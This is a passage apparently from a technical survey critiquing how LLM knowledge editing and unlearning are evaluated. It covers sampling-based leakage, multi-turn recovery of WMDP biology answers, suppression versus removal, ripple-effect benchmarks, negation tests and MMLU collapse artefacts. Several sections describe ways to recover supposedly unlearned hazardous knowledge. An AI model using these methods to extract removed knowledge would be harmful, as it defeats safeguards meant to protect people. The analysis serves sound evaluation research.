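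$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big].$$

Drawing only $k$ answers would give a noisy estimate, so they draw $n = 200$ and calculate what an average group of $k$ would contain. If the score is simply yes or no and $c$ of the 200 answers reveal the fact, the estimate for that question is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For ten revealing answers out of 200 and $k = 20$, this gives 66%, close to the 64% from the simpler formula.

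They tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's invented authors and used a second model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. The table gives the percentage of forget-set questions for which at least one answer revealed the fact. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. The retrained model never saw the forget-set authors.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
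| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

NPO rises from 20.6% with one answer to 74.5% with 128, while the retrained model, which can only be guessing, rises from 16.9% to 62.2%. The evidence of under-forgetting is the gap between the two, which grows from about 4 points to 12. By that measure NPO did not remove everything, and with 128 answers it had closed only about half the distance between the original model and the retrained one. Reisizadeh and colleagues put more weight on the rise itself and conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Their BLUR-NPO result doesn't support so broad a claim, because that model revealed less than the retrained one at every number of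 answers.

The leaks are also concentrated in certain questions, which the 20.6% average doesn't show. If every question had that same chance of a leak, 16 answers to each would expose nearly all the facts, but the measured figure is 55.8%.

Sampling settings also affect whether the old answer leaks. Temperature controls how much weight unlikely tokens receive. Top-p limits each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. On TOFU, raising the temperature had little effect while top-p stayed at 0.2, probably because such a low limit often leaves only one token to choose from. Raising top-p to 1 caused leaks even at a low temperature. Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that the first token is the main barrier. In their example, once the model samples the "1" of "13 years", the rest of the answer becomes very likely.

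Their own method, RULE, samples answers during training and adds the ones that leak to the forget set for the next round. It kept leakage to 4.1% after 128 answers. But the test reused the questions in the forget set, so it doesn't show what a reverse or indirect question would reveal.

### Corrections and earlier conversation

People also ask again when they think an answer is wrong. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested this with the biology questions in WMDP. In one condition, they told the model when its first answer was wrong and asked for the correct one. In another, they asked it to reconsider without saying whether it had been right. The table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a calculated row for pure guessing added for comparison.

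| Model | First answer (%) | After being told of errors (%) | After being asked to reconsider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.9 | 83.0 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 41.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 26.8 |
| Pure guessing | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so telling the model its answer is wrong is a strong hint. A model that guesses at first and then picks at random from the three remaining options will correct a third of its errors, raising its accuracy from 25% to 50%. Against that baseline, NPO's 69.7% is a recovery of about 20 points, not the 45 suggested by comparing it with the first answer.

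The request to reconsider gives no such hint, so it is the cleaner test. NPO still rose to 47.8%, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. The result depends on the model, though. On Zephyr, another open model, NPO stayed at about 25% after the same request, although versions of NPO that also trained on retained material reached about 36%.

RMU hardly changed in these tests. Pan and Wang suspect rigidity, because the Llama model unlearned with RMU changed its answer only 18% of the time when they told it that it was wrong. But rigidity may not fully explain the result. When they barred each model from repeating its wrong answer, RMU chose correctly 37% of the time, not far above the 33% expected by chance, while NPO reached 60%. RMU therefore showed little remaining knowledge on these questions even when it had to choose again. SUITE found the opposite for RMU on indirect questions,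 so RMU's success seems to depend heavily on what the developers want removed and how the tester asks.

Pan and Wang also held a conversation with the model before asking the test question. In the Llama models, even open-ended talk about sociology brought back some of the biology answers. In Zephyr, recovery mainly followed earlier multiple-choice questions. During these conversations, a simulated user confirmed right answers and corrected wrong ones, so part of the effect may come from the model returning to ordinary question answering. That would still be under-forgetting, since a conversation about sociology could not have taught the model the biology. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, and open-ended questions might recover more or less of the knowledge.

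### Edited models outside the usual test

For editing, the largest measured gap is between the standard evaluation and ordinary question answering. Yang and colleagues used methods with reported success of about 96% to correct a Llama-2 model's mistakes, and average success was only 38.5%. Across three models and all the methods they tried, the average fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. They made each of these edits to a fresh copy of the model. When they instead made 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10%.

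Teacher forcing accounts for only part of the gap. The realistic test also adds instructions before the question, lets the answer run to its natural end and has an LLM judge grade it. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memory, lost the most accuracy. On Llama-3, GRACE fell from 99.9% to 1.8% on questions from everyday datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors after the correct answer. In those cases the new fact appeared, so the low score doesn't mean that the old one survived.

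*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* helps separate these effects by scoring the same 1,000 edits with and without teacher forcing. Each edit replaced a Llama-3 model's own answer with the reference answer from zsRE. The model was also asked to choose between its old answer and the new one, then asked again after being shown a passage that supported the old answer. RLEdit and UltraEdit are designed for long sequences of edits.

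| Model | New answer, teacher forcing (%) | New answer, free generation (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) | Chooses it after a passage for the old answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Removing teacher forcing lowers scores by 18 to 31 points. The first row shows that the usual method inflates scores, since it gives even the unedited model 45.7%.

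The third column of figures is the basis for what *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* calls surface compliance, in which a model writes the new answer in free generation but doesn't choose it when the old answer is also an option. In the paper's example, an edited model correctly writes that Superman belongs to the DC Universe, then picks its old answer, "New Gods", from a list. After RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it only 41.9% of the time, little more than before the edit. When the options included "uncertain", the paper reports that models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit chose the new answer even less often than the unedited model did.

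The results show that the edit didn't carry over from one kind of question to another. The researchers go further and interpret this as a sign that the edit never replaced the model's belief. However, the multiple-choice question shows the model the old answer, which no user would do by accident, and an edit could damage a model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions in general. AlphaEdit's success was almost the same in free generation and multiple choice, which suggests that the test does detect something real.

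The last column is weaker evidence that the old fact survives. AlphaEdit's score fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, but a model that relies on a passage in its prompt is doing what many applications require. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the researchers edited the same facts again, replacing the new answers with false ones and then restoring the new answers. AlphaEdit's score in the choice test reached only 56.8% the second time, so the earlier edits had left traces that made the model harder to correct.

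### Suppression or removal

Researchers disagree about whether a model that no longer gives an answer has forgotten it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean removing the influence of particular training data. Like Zhang and colleagues, they take a model retrained without the forget set as the standard. Because training involves chance, they compare distributions over possible models:

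$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big) \le \tau .$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ is the model retrained on all the training data $D$ except the forget set $F$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of each, and $\tau$ is the largest difference the developer will accept. The comparison can use the models' weights or their behaviour. Under this definition, training a model to refuse counts as suppression rather than unlearning.

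Their main argument concerns what a model learns beyond individual facts. Suppose a company trained a model on mathematical solutions that it had no right to use. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on them. It would pass a test that only checked for the original solutions, although the company would have kept the benefit of the data.

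The practical objection is that many people who ask for removal only care about disclosure. If no user can get a person's private address out of a chatbot, that person may not mind what remains in the weights. Yoon and colleagues accept preventing disclosure as a legitimate goal, but point out that suppressed knowledge often comes back after rewording, further training or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). A second objection is that retraining a large model just for comparison is too expensive for anyone. Yoon and colleagues answer that researchers should then name the best available substitute, or claim only to have prevented disclosure.

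The hardest objection to Yoon and colleagues' definition is that a retrained model may still state the fact. Removing one news report about Challenger would leave thousands of others, and the retrained model would still answer questions about the disaster. Yoon and colleagues accept this because their definition lets the model use any data left in its training set, but someone who wants the fact itself gone would call it a failure.

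On TOFU, the two standards favor different methods. RULE is clearly the best at preventing disclosure, revealing 4.1% of the facts after 128 answers. But the retrained model reveals 62.2%, so by Yoon and colleagues' standard RULE reveals far too little, and BLUR-NPO, at 55.2%, is closer to the target. SUITE has no retrained model, so it can't measure removal in their sense. Its percentages describe disclosure, as does the term "under-forgetting" as defined here.

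Further training can partly test which facts remain in a model's weights. Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four SUITE topics together, then trained the models again on questions they were still supposed to answer. Those questions don't contain the forgotten facts, so facts that return were probably still in the model. For Llama, the share of facts revealed rose from 38% to 62% with gradient difference and from 35% to 51% with NPO, but only from 8% to 11% with JensUn++. On a model from Mistral, the share with JensUn++ rose from 0% to 23%, so nearly a quarter of the facts had remained despite a perfect score. The test can also miss facts that remain. On the Mistral model, the share with NPO fell from 62% to 54% after the extra training, and a fact that stays hidden through one round of training might still return in another.

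## Over-spreading and missed consequences among related facts

A model that always gives the new date for the double helix can still get related facts wrong in two opposite ways. It over-spreads if it also changes a related but independent fact, such as the year scientists discovered RNA. It misses a consequence if it leaves an entailed fact unchanged, such as the nine years it previously counted between the discovery and the 1962 Nobel Prize. A method that spreads its changes more widely may fix the second error but cause the first, so developers need to know which error the model is making.

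### Which related answers should change

Similarity of topic is a poor guide to whether an edit should change an answer. Suppose an edit moves the discovery of the double helix from 1953 to 1955, and a tester asks whether scientists made the discovery before climbers first reached the top of Everest in May 1953. The original answer is yes, because James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure in February 1953 and published it in April. After the edit, the answer must be no. But a tester who sorted questions by topic might label this one unrelated because it is half about mountaineering, and so count the correct "no" as damage.

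The label also depends on the particular edit. If the edit had moved the discovery to 1952, the answer would have stayed yes. The reliable way to label a question is to work out its answer with the old fact and again with the new one, holding everything else fixed. The fact is entailed if the two answers differ.

| Question | Answer with 1953 | Answer with 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the discovery come before the first ascent of Everest in May 1953? | Yes | No |
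| Did it come before the first Moon landing in 1969? | Yes | Yes |
| Who discovered the double helix? | Watson and Crick | Watson and Crick |
| On what day did the journal Nature publish the discovery? | 25 April 1953 | Unknown |

The Moon question depends on the date, but its answer is the same for either date, so it can't be used to test whether the edit affected the model's reasoning. In the last question, the old answer must be wrong after the edit because a discovery made in 1955 couldn't have been published in 1953, but the edit doesn't provide a new day.

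In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) edit models with whole events instead of single triples. Their test includes cases where an event makes an old fact false without supplying the new one. In their example, Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. He can't still be Inter Miami's captain, but the news doesn't name a successor, so the right answer to who captains the team is "unknown". That is the right answer to 797 of their 2,171 test questions about facts that an event changes.

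The models tested are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. When the prompt described the event, GPT-4 correctly answered 63.6% of the questions whose correct answer was "unknown" and 79.9% of those with a definite new answer. Most of the other models had a similar or larger gap. GPT-3.5 was the exception, scoring 67.8% on the "unknown" questions and 60.0% on the others, but it may just have been more likely to answer "unknown".

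GPT-4 also did worse when a question needed a further fact, such as which league Inter Milan plays in. It answered 62.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 79.5% of the rest. It could recall 95.7% of the further facts when asked for them, so missing knowledge explains little of the gap. Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure to reason from the event to its consequences.

In the same experiment, GPT-4 over-spread the edit to other facts about the same people and clubs. The event gave no reason to change these facts, but GPT-4 gave the same answer before and after the edit only 56.9% of the time. The scoring required an exact match, so some answers may have changed only in wording.

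### Two formulas that add up to one

Luo and colleagues measure the two errors with a pair of formulas. The Collateral Change Ratio (CCR) is meant to capture over-spreading, and Residual Retention (RR) is meant to capture changes that don't spread far enough:

$$\text{CCR} = \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{related}}|}\sum_{x \in Q_{\text{related}}} d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x),\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

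$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{related}}|}\sum_{x \in Q_{\text{related}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x) = y_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $Q_{\text{related}}$ is the set of related questions, $y_\theta(x)$ is the old model's answer and $\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x)$ is the changed model's answer. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Luo and colleagues leave the distance $d$ open, but one of the options they name is label change, which is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it stays the same:

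$$d = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x) \neq y_\theta(x)\big] = 1 - \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x) = y_\theta(x)\big].$$

Averaging both sides over the related questions gives

$$\text{CCR} = 1 - \text{RR}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{CCR} + \text{RR} = 1 .$$

With this distance, the formulas for over-spreading and retention measure the same thing. If a model changes 30% of its related answers, a tester can report 30% over-spreading or 70% retention, and either figure can look like a failure. The two figures always add up to 100%, so no edit can make both low.

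This link would not hold under KL divergence, the other option that Luo and colleagues name. But KL divergence has no upper limit, so it wouldn't naturally produce the percentages in their charts. The chart axes run from 18% to 28% for CCR and from 72% to 82% for RR, as you would expect if one were 100% minus the other.

A small example shows what the formulas miss. Suppose a tester asks ten related questions, four about entailed facts and six about independent ones.

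| Edit | Entailed answers changed | Independent answers changed | CCR | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 40% | 60% |
| Faulty | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 40% | 60% |

The faulty edit got eight of the ten questions wrong, but its scores are the same as those of the correct edit.

In practice, Luo and colleagues estimated both quantities from accuracy on multi-hop questions, which take several steps of reasoning. They used 1 minus this accuracy for over-spreading after editing and the accuracy itself for insufficient spreading after unlearning, so these also add up to 1 on the same answers. Suppose an edit should change the gap before the Nobel Prize from nine years to seven. A model that correctly makes this change raises its over-spreading score if "accuracy" means giving the old answer. If it means giving the new answer, a model that wrongly keeps nine years raises the score,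 although nothing has spread.

The benchmark's labels don't reliably identify which answers should change after an edit. Luo and colleagues class all multi-hop questions as ones whose answers should change, but their DNA example asks which scientists' discovery influenced modern genetics, and a new date doesn't change who the scientists were. Their introduction gives an example of the opposite problem, in which an edit makes Lyon the capital of France. They correctly note that the model should then stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital, but their formula would count that correction as collateral change.

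### Separate scores for separate errors

The repair is to label each related question as entailed or independent before testing the model. Let $E$ be the entailed questions and $I$ the independent ones. The over-spreading rate $O$ and the missed-consequence rate $M$ are then

$$O = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x \in I}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x) \neq y_\theta(x)\big], \qquad M = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x) = y_\theta(x)\big].$$

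The correct edit in the example scores zero on both. The faulty one has an over-spreading rate of 67% and a missed-consequence rate of 100%. Rewriting the old measure in these terms explains why it couldn't separate them:

$$\text{CCR} = \frac{|I|\,O + |E|\,(1-M)}{|I|+|E|}.$$

CCR goes up when a model over-spreads more, but also when it misses fewer consequences.

An entailed answer can change and still be wrong, as when a model says there were eight years between the discovery and the prize instead of seven. This isn't strictly a missed consequence, so testers need to count it separately. The model may also have held a wrong belief before the edit. If it dated the prize to 1960, it would already have said "seven years", and a tester who expects "seven" after the edit would mark an unchanged answer as a success. The no-change control detects this error.

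### Ripple-effect tests

Researchers call the consequences of an edit its ripple effects. Two early benchmarks for them were MQuAKE, from 2023, which uses multi-hop questions, and RippleEdits, from 2024, which also checks facts that should stay the same. RippleEdits is still in use, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives definitions of its measures:

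- **Logical generalization** is whether facts that follow from the edit by a logical rule change with it.
- **Compositionality** is whether the model can combine the edited fact with another one. The first type continues from the new answer, as in "Which league does Messi play in?" The second reaches the edited subject through another fact, as in "Which club does the winner of the 2023 Ballon d'Or play for?"
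- **Subject aliasing** is whether the edit still works when the question uses another name for the subject.
- **Relation specificity** is whether independent facts about the subject stay the same.
- **Preservation** is whether other valid answers to the same question survive, such as a person's remaining siblings after an edit adds one.

*SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method unrelated to the SUITE benchmark and reports results for 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

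| Measure | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality, first type | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality, second type | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

AlphaEdit both missed consequences and spread edits too far. It updated only about a fifth of the logically implied facts, and it scored below 60% on independent facts about the same subjects. A single score for related facts would have combined the two errors. SUIT did slightly better on the implied facts and worse on the independent ones, though with 100 edits these differences could be due to chance. The identical zeros and perfect scores also suggest that some measures had few questions or were too hard or too easy to separate the methods.

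*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mechanical rule for the labelling. The team drew facts in 25 subject areas from Wikidata and linked them into chains of up to four triples, which a language model wrote out as sentences to complete. The answer should reflect the edit if the chain contains the whole edited triple, and stay the same if it contains only part of the triple or none of it. For the DNA edit, the Everest question needs the whole triple, so its answer should reflect the edit. The RNA question shares only the relation "discovered in", so its answer should stay the same.

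The rule is easy to apply to 317,000 entries, but it can mislabel questions like the one about the Moon landing, which uses the whole triple even though its answer doesn't change. The rule therefore works best alongside working out each answer twice.

The next table gives Chen and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.1-8B. SERAC stores edits in a separate memory and uses a second model for questions that seem related to them.

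| Method | Edited fact (%) | Questions that depend on it (%) | Questions that should stay the same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

GRACE scored almost perfectly on the edited facts, but its score on questions that depend on them was the same as the unedited model's. AlphaEdit scored only three points higher on those questions. SERAC and IKE did much better on them, but also changed more answers that should have stayed the same. Both had an advantage, because SERAC was trained on similar edits and IKE's prompt included examples of them.

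The middle column tests rewordings and alternative names as well as consequences, and the unedited model already answers half of its questions correctly because the edits are real facts. Chen and colleagues found that most editors did worse as these questions combined more features, so scores on multi-step consequences alone could be lower.

AlphaEdit scores 98.7% on UniEdit's questions whose answers should stay the same, but only 59.7% on relation specificity. The two scores come from different kinds of questions. UniEdit's questions can share the edit's subject, relation or object, or start from a random Wikidata item. The relation-specificity questions are all about the edited subject, where an edit is most likely to change other facts by mistake. The lower score agrees with the low factual consistency that Rosati and colleagues found in articles about edited subjects.

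### Facts close to an unlearned topic

In unlearning, a missed consequence is a form of under-forgetting, and over-spreading is called over-forgetting. SUITE tests for over-forgetting in detail. Peleg and colleagues arranged questions in 16 tiers by how close they are to the topic the model should forget. For the Challenger disaster, the nearest tier covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. More distant tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, then other space missions and accidents. Questions from the five most distant tiers never appear in training.

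Two more groups of questions resemble the forgotten ones only on the surface. Questions in one group have the same form, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Questions in the other share a word, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor.

The table shows the percentage of questions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly after training on the narrow data, whose retain questions came only from tiers 1 to 5.

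| Method | Nearest tier | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form | Shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36 | 70 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 12 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 20 | 64 |
| JensUn | 0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24 | 64 |
| RMU | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36 | 70 |

On the nearest tier, accuracy fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%. Even JensUn++, which lost no accuracy on questions with the same form or a shared word, got every question about the shuttle Challenger wrong. The training data had examples about the disaster to forget and examples about other missions to keep, but nothing to separate the disaster from the rest of the shuttle's history. When asked for the year of Challenger's first flight, the unchanged model correctly answered 1983, JensUn++ refused to answer,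 and PDU replied that Challenger had never existed.

Beyond the nearest tier, the training method mattered more. JensUn, JensUn++ and RMU, which train the model to keep its original outputs or activations on the retain set, lost little. Gradient difference, NPO and PDU, which train on the correct answers instead, lost more.

A narrower test would have missed these losses. NPO scored 76.5% on reworded versions of retain questions from its training data, compared with 27.7% for the unchanged model. It scored only 20.8% on new questions from the same tiers. The model had learned the answers to the retain questions it was trained on while losing other knowledge about the same subjects.

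SUITE's own training data adds questions from the nearest tier and the more distant tiers, and questions that share a form or a word with the forgotten questions. The next table gives average accuracy across all retain questions. The unchanged model scores 51.1% on them.

| Method | Narrow training data (%) | SUITE training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 |
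| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Peleg and colleagues write that both forgetting and retention improve for every method except RMU. But retention improved for every method except NPO, where it fell by a point, and it rose by almost three points for RMU.

Better data also reduced over-forgetting in the nearest tier, but did not eliminate it. JensUn++ rose from 0% to 36% on the Challenger questions. The available figures for the other methods were measured after unlearning all four topics in turn, and are averages over the three topics that have a nearest tier. Gradient difference, NPO, PDU and JensUn scored between 17% and 31%, compared with 44% for the unchanged model.

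It is less clear which added questions helped. Average accuracy fell from 50.5% to 49.5% when Peleg and colleagues left the shared-word questions out of JensUn++'s training. Leaving out the same-form questions lowered it to 48.5%. They suggest the shared-word questions made little difference because the nearest tier already contains the word "Challenger". They did not report a run without the nearest tier, which would have been the most informative comparison.

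These figures probably understate how many answers changed. SUITE scores answers against the truth, whereas over-spreading means that the model's answer differs from its old one. The unchanged model was already wrong on 56% of the nearest tier, and replacing one of those wrong answers with another wouldn't affect the score.

### Errors triggered by a name

A model may react to a word in the question instead of its meaning. RMU, for example, produced nonsense whenever "Challenger" was capitalized. Other methods trained on the narrow data had milder problems on the same ten harmless questions. JensUn inserted "No", the start of its trained refusal, into six answers, but into only two when "challenger" was lowercase. NPO brought up the disaster twice, unprompted. Gradient difference gave broken answers with either spelling, which suggests general damage more than a reaction to the word. PDU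 and JensUn++ wrote fluently throughout.

The comparison needs the unchanged model's answer to each spelling of the question as a control. When asked which Royal Navy ship gave Challenger Deep its name, the unchanged model answered "HMS Challenger", but when the question had "challenger" in lowercase, it answered "Trieste", the name of a diving vessel. Without the control, a tester could wrongly blame unlearning for the second answer.

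Edited models can also respond to a name regardless of the words around it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with negation. In one example, an edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the model is then given "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" to complete. A model that had learned the new fact should complete this with anything except "English".

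The error is plausible because ROME and its successors act at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The word "not" can affect the answer only through later processing. For the same reason, an edit can spread to other facts about a subject when the question puts the name first.

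Liu and colleagues tested nine such methods, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest of the nine methods' scores on Llama-3-8B. The last column comes from a reversed experiment, in which they edited the negated statement ("is not English") into the model and then asked the ordinary question.

| Dataset | New answer to the ordinary question (%) | New answer to the negated question (%) | Edited with "is not", then asked the ordinary question (%) |
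|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 |
| zsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 67–82 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 34–56 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The results for negated questions don't support this for WikiCounterFact, where the models gave the forbidden answer only 4% to 8% of the time. The comparison also lacks an unedited model, which might complete "is not" with "English" fairly often, since English is a common language and the sentence would be true.

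The reversed experiment is more convincing because CounterFact's false answers are unlikely ones, so an unedited model would rarely say that Darrieux's mother tongue was English. After edits denying answers like this (stating that it was *not* English), models gave the denied answer to 76% to 86% of the questions. The edits had linked the name to the answer, and the "not" had little effect.

Liu and colleagues also tested for the opposite error, a missed consequence, by asking whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. The correct reply follows directly from the edit. On CounterFact, a Qwen2.5 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 93.4% of ordinary questions but answered "true" to only 37.3% of the matching statements. It also gave the new answer to 72.2% of the negated questions, so it both over-applied the edit and missed an obvious consequence of it. The true-or-false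 result is weaker evidence than the negation result, because the correct reply was always "true" and a model that tends to answer "false" would also score badly.

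## Knowledge drift on unrelated questions

An edit to the date of the double helix can also damage answers that have nothing to do with DNA. If a model named Lima as the capital of Peru before the edit and names Quito afterwards, its knowledge has drifted. Knowledge drift is a loss of accuracy on unrelated facts, relative to the unchanged model's answers to the same questions. For a set $U$ of unrelated questions, the drift is

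$$D = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U}\big(c_{\theta}(x) - c_{\theta'}(x)\big),$$

where $c_\theta(x)$ is 1 if the old model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_{\theta'}(x)$ is the same for the changed model.

Drift, measured as the change in accuracy, is a net figure. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before an edit and 74 afterwards, the drift is 6 points, but the model may have lost 6 correct answers, or lost 16 and gained 10. Testers should report losses and gains separately, and a paired significance test requires both counts.

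Drift affects answers to unrelated questions, whereas over-spreading affects related facts, such as the year for RNA. Drift also differs from general breakdown, in which the model stops answering the question at all and outputs text such as "the the the" instead of a wrong answer such as "Quito". Accuracy falls in both cases, so a tester can't distinguish them from the score alone.

Rosati and colleagues use "drift" for faults within a text. In machine learning, the word also often refers to change over time, as when a model's training data goes out of date.

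### MMLU scores after an edit

Luo and colleagues tested for drift with MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table shows the MMLU scores after AlphaEdit edits with different numbers of training examples, averaged over the four subjects and three question levels.

| Model | 1 example (%) | 10 examples (%) | 100 examples (%) | 1,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
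| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.3 | 58.2 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 49.8 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.3 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Mistral-Large-123B | 82.2 | 24.8 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Llama-3.3-70B shows no drift. Mistral-Small's score falls from 73% to about 24% after ten examples, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The published scores for 10,000 examples are identical to those for 1,000 in all 13 models, so they add no evidence about larger edits.

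Luo and colleagues conclude that larger models preserve unrelated knowledge better. However, Mistral-Large, the largest model they tested, collapsed as quickly as Mistral-Small. The choice of edited fact also matters. Llama-3-8B stayed near 63% after most edits but fell to about 24% after two of the three physics edits.

The results also lack a score for the unedited models. The closest substitute is the score after one training example, but it isn't always reliable. Llama-3.2-1B scores 44% after one example of editing but 33% after one example of unlearning. Either a single unlearning example lowered the score by 11 points or the two tests differed in some other way. A control with no changes to the model would show which.

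Unlearning did little damage in the nine models with usable figures; each model's MMLU scores varied by at most three points. The figures for the other four, the Mistral and Gemma models, are unusable because all or nearly all of their published unlearning scores duplicate the editing scores.

### One letter for every question

Some of the collapsed scores are suspiciously exact. The figure 22.95% appears more than 20 times, across four models and all four subjects. Random guessing would not produce it. On 14,042 questions, guessing has a standard deviation of

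$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.37 \text{ percentage points},$$

so 22.95% is more than five standard deviations below 25%.

A model that always answers with the same letter will score the share of questions for which that letter is correct. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists those shares for MMLU. The next table compares them with scores that recur in Luo and colleagues' results. The last column shows accuracy on questions about the edited topic in the same runs.

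| Letter | Share of correct answers (%) | Recurring score (%) | Models | Accuracy on the edited topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.9 | 22.95 | Both Mistral and both Gemma models | 45.83 in biology and history, 54.17 in economics, 58.33 in physics |
| B | 24.7 | None | None | None |
| C | 25.5 | 25.51 | Both Mistral models | 0 in history and physics |
| D | 26.9 | 26.89 | Mistral-Large | 0 in biology and history |

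The two figures for A agree, because 3,222 correct answers out of 14,042 is 22.9455%, which rounds to 22.9% at one decimal place and 22.95% at two. Many other scores, such as 22.97% and 23.00%, would also be consistent with a model that answers "A" almost every time.

The last column supports the same explanation. All the scores on the edited topic are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each test had 24 questions. When the MMLU score is 22.95%, every model scores 11 out of 24 in biology, 11 in history, 14 in physics, and, with one exception, 13 in economics. These would be the numbers of questions whose correct answer is A. Luo and colleagues print one sample question per subject, and the correct answer to all four is A.

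A damaged model can therefore look like a successfully edited one. Gemma-2B answered 1 of 24 biology questions correctly after one example at the root level and 11 after 1,000 examples, while its MMLU score fell from 30.5% to 22.95%. Luo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which editing improves accuracy on the edited topic but harms other knowledge. In the collapsed models, both changes could come from a tendency to answer "A". This doesn't explain every gain, since Llama-3.3-70B rose from 21% to 62.5% on economics with its MMLU score intact.

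The usual scoring method makes this failure easy to miss. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the tester compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D after the question and takes the highest as the model's answer. This always produces a valid letter, even if the model would have written nonsense if it generated freely.

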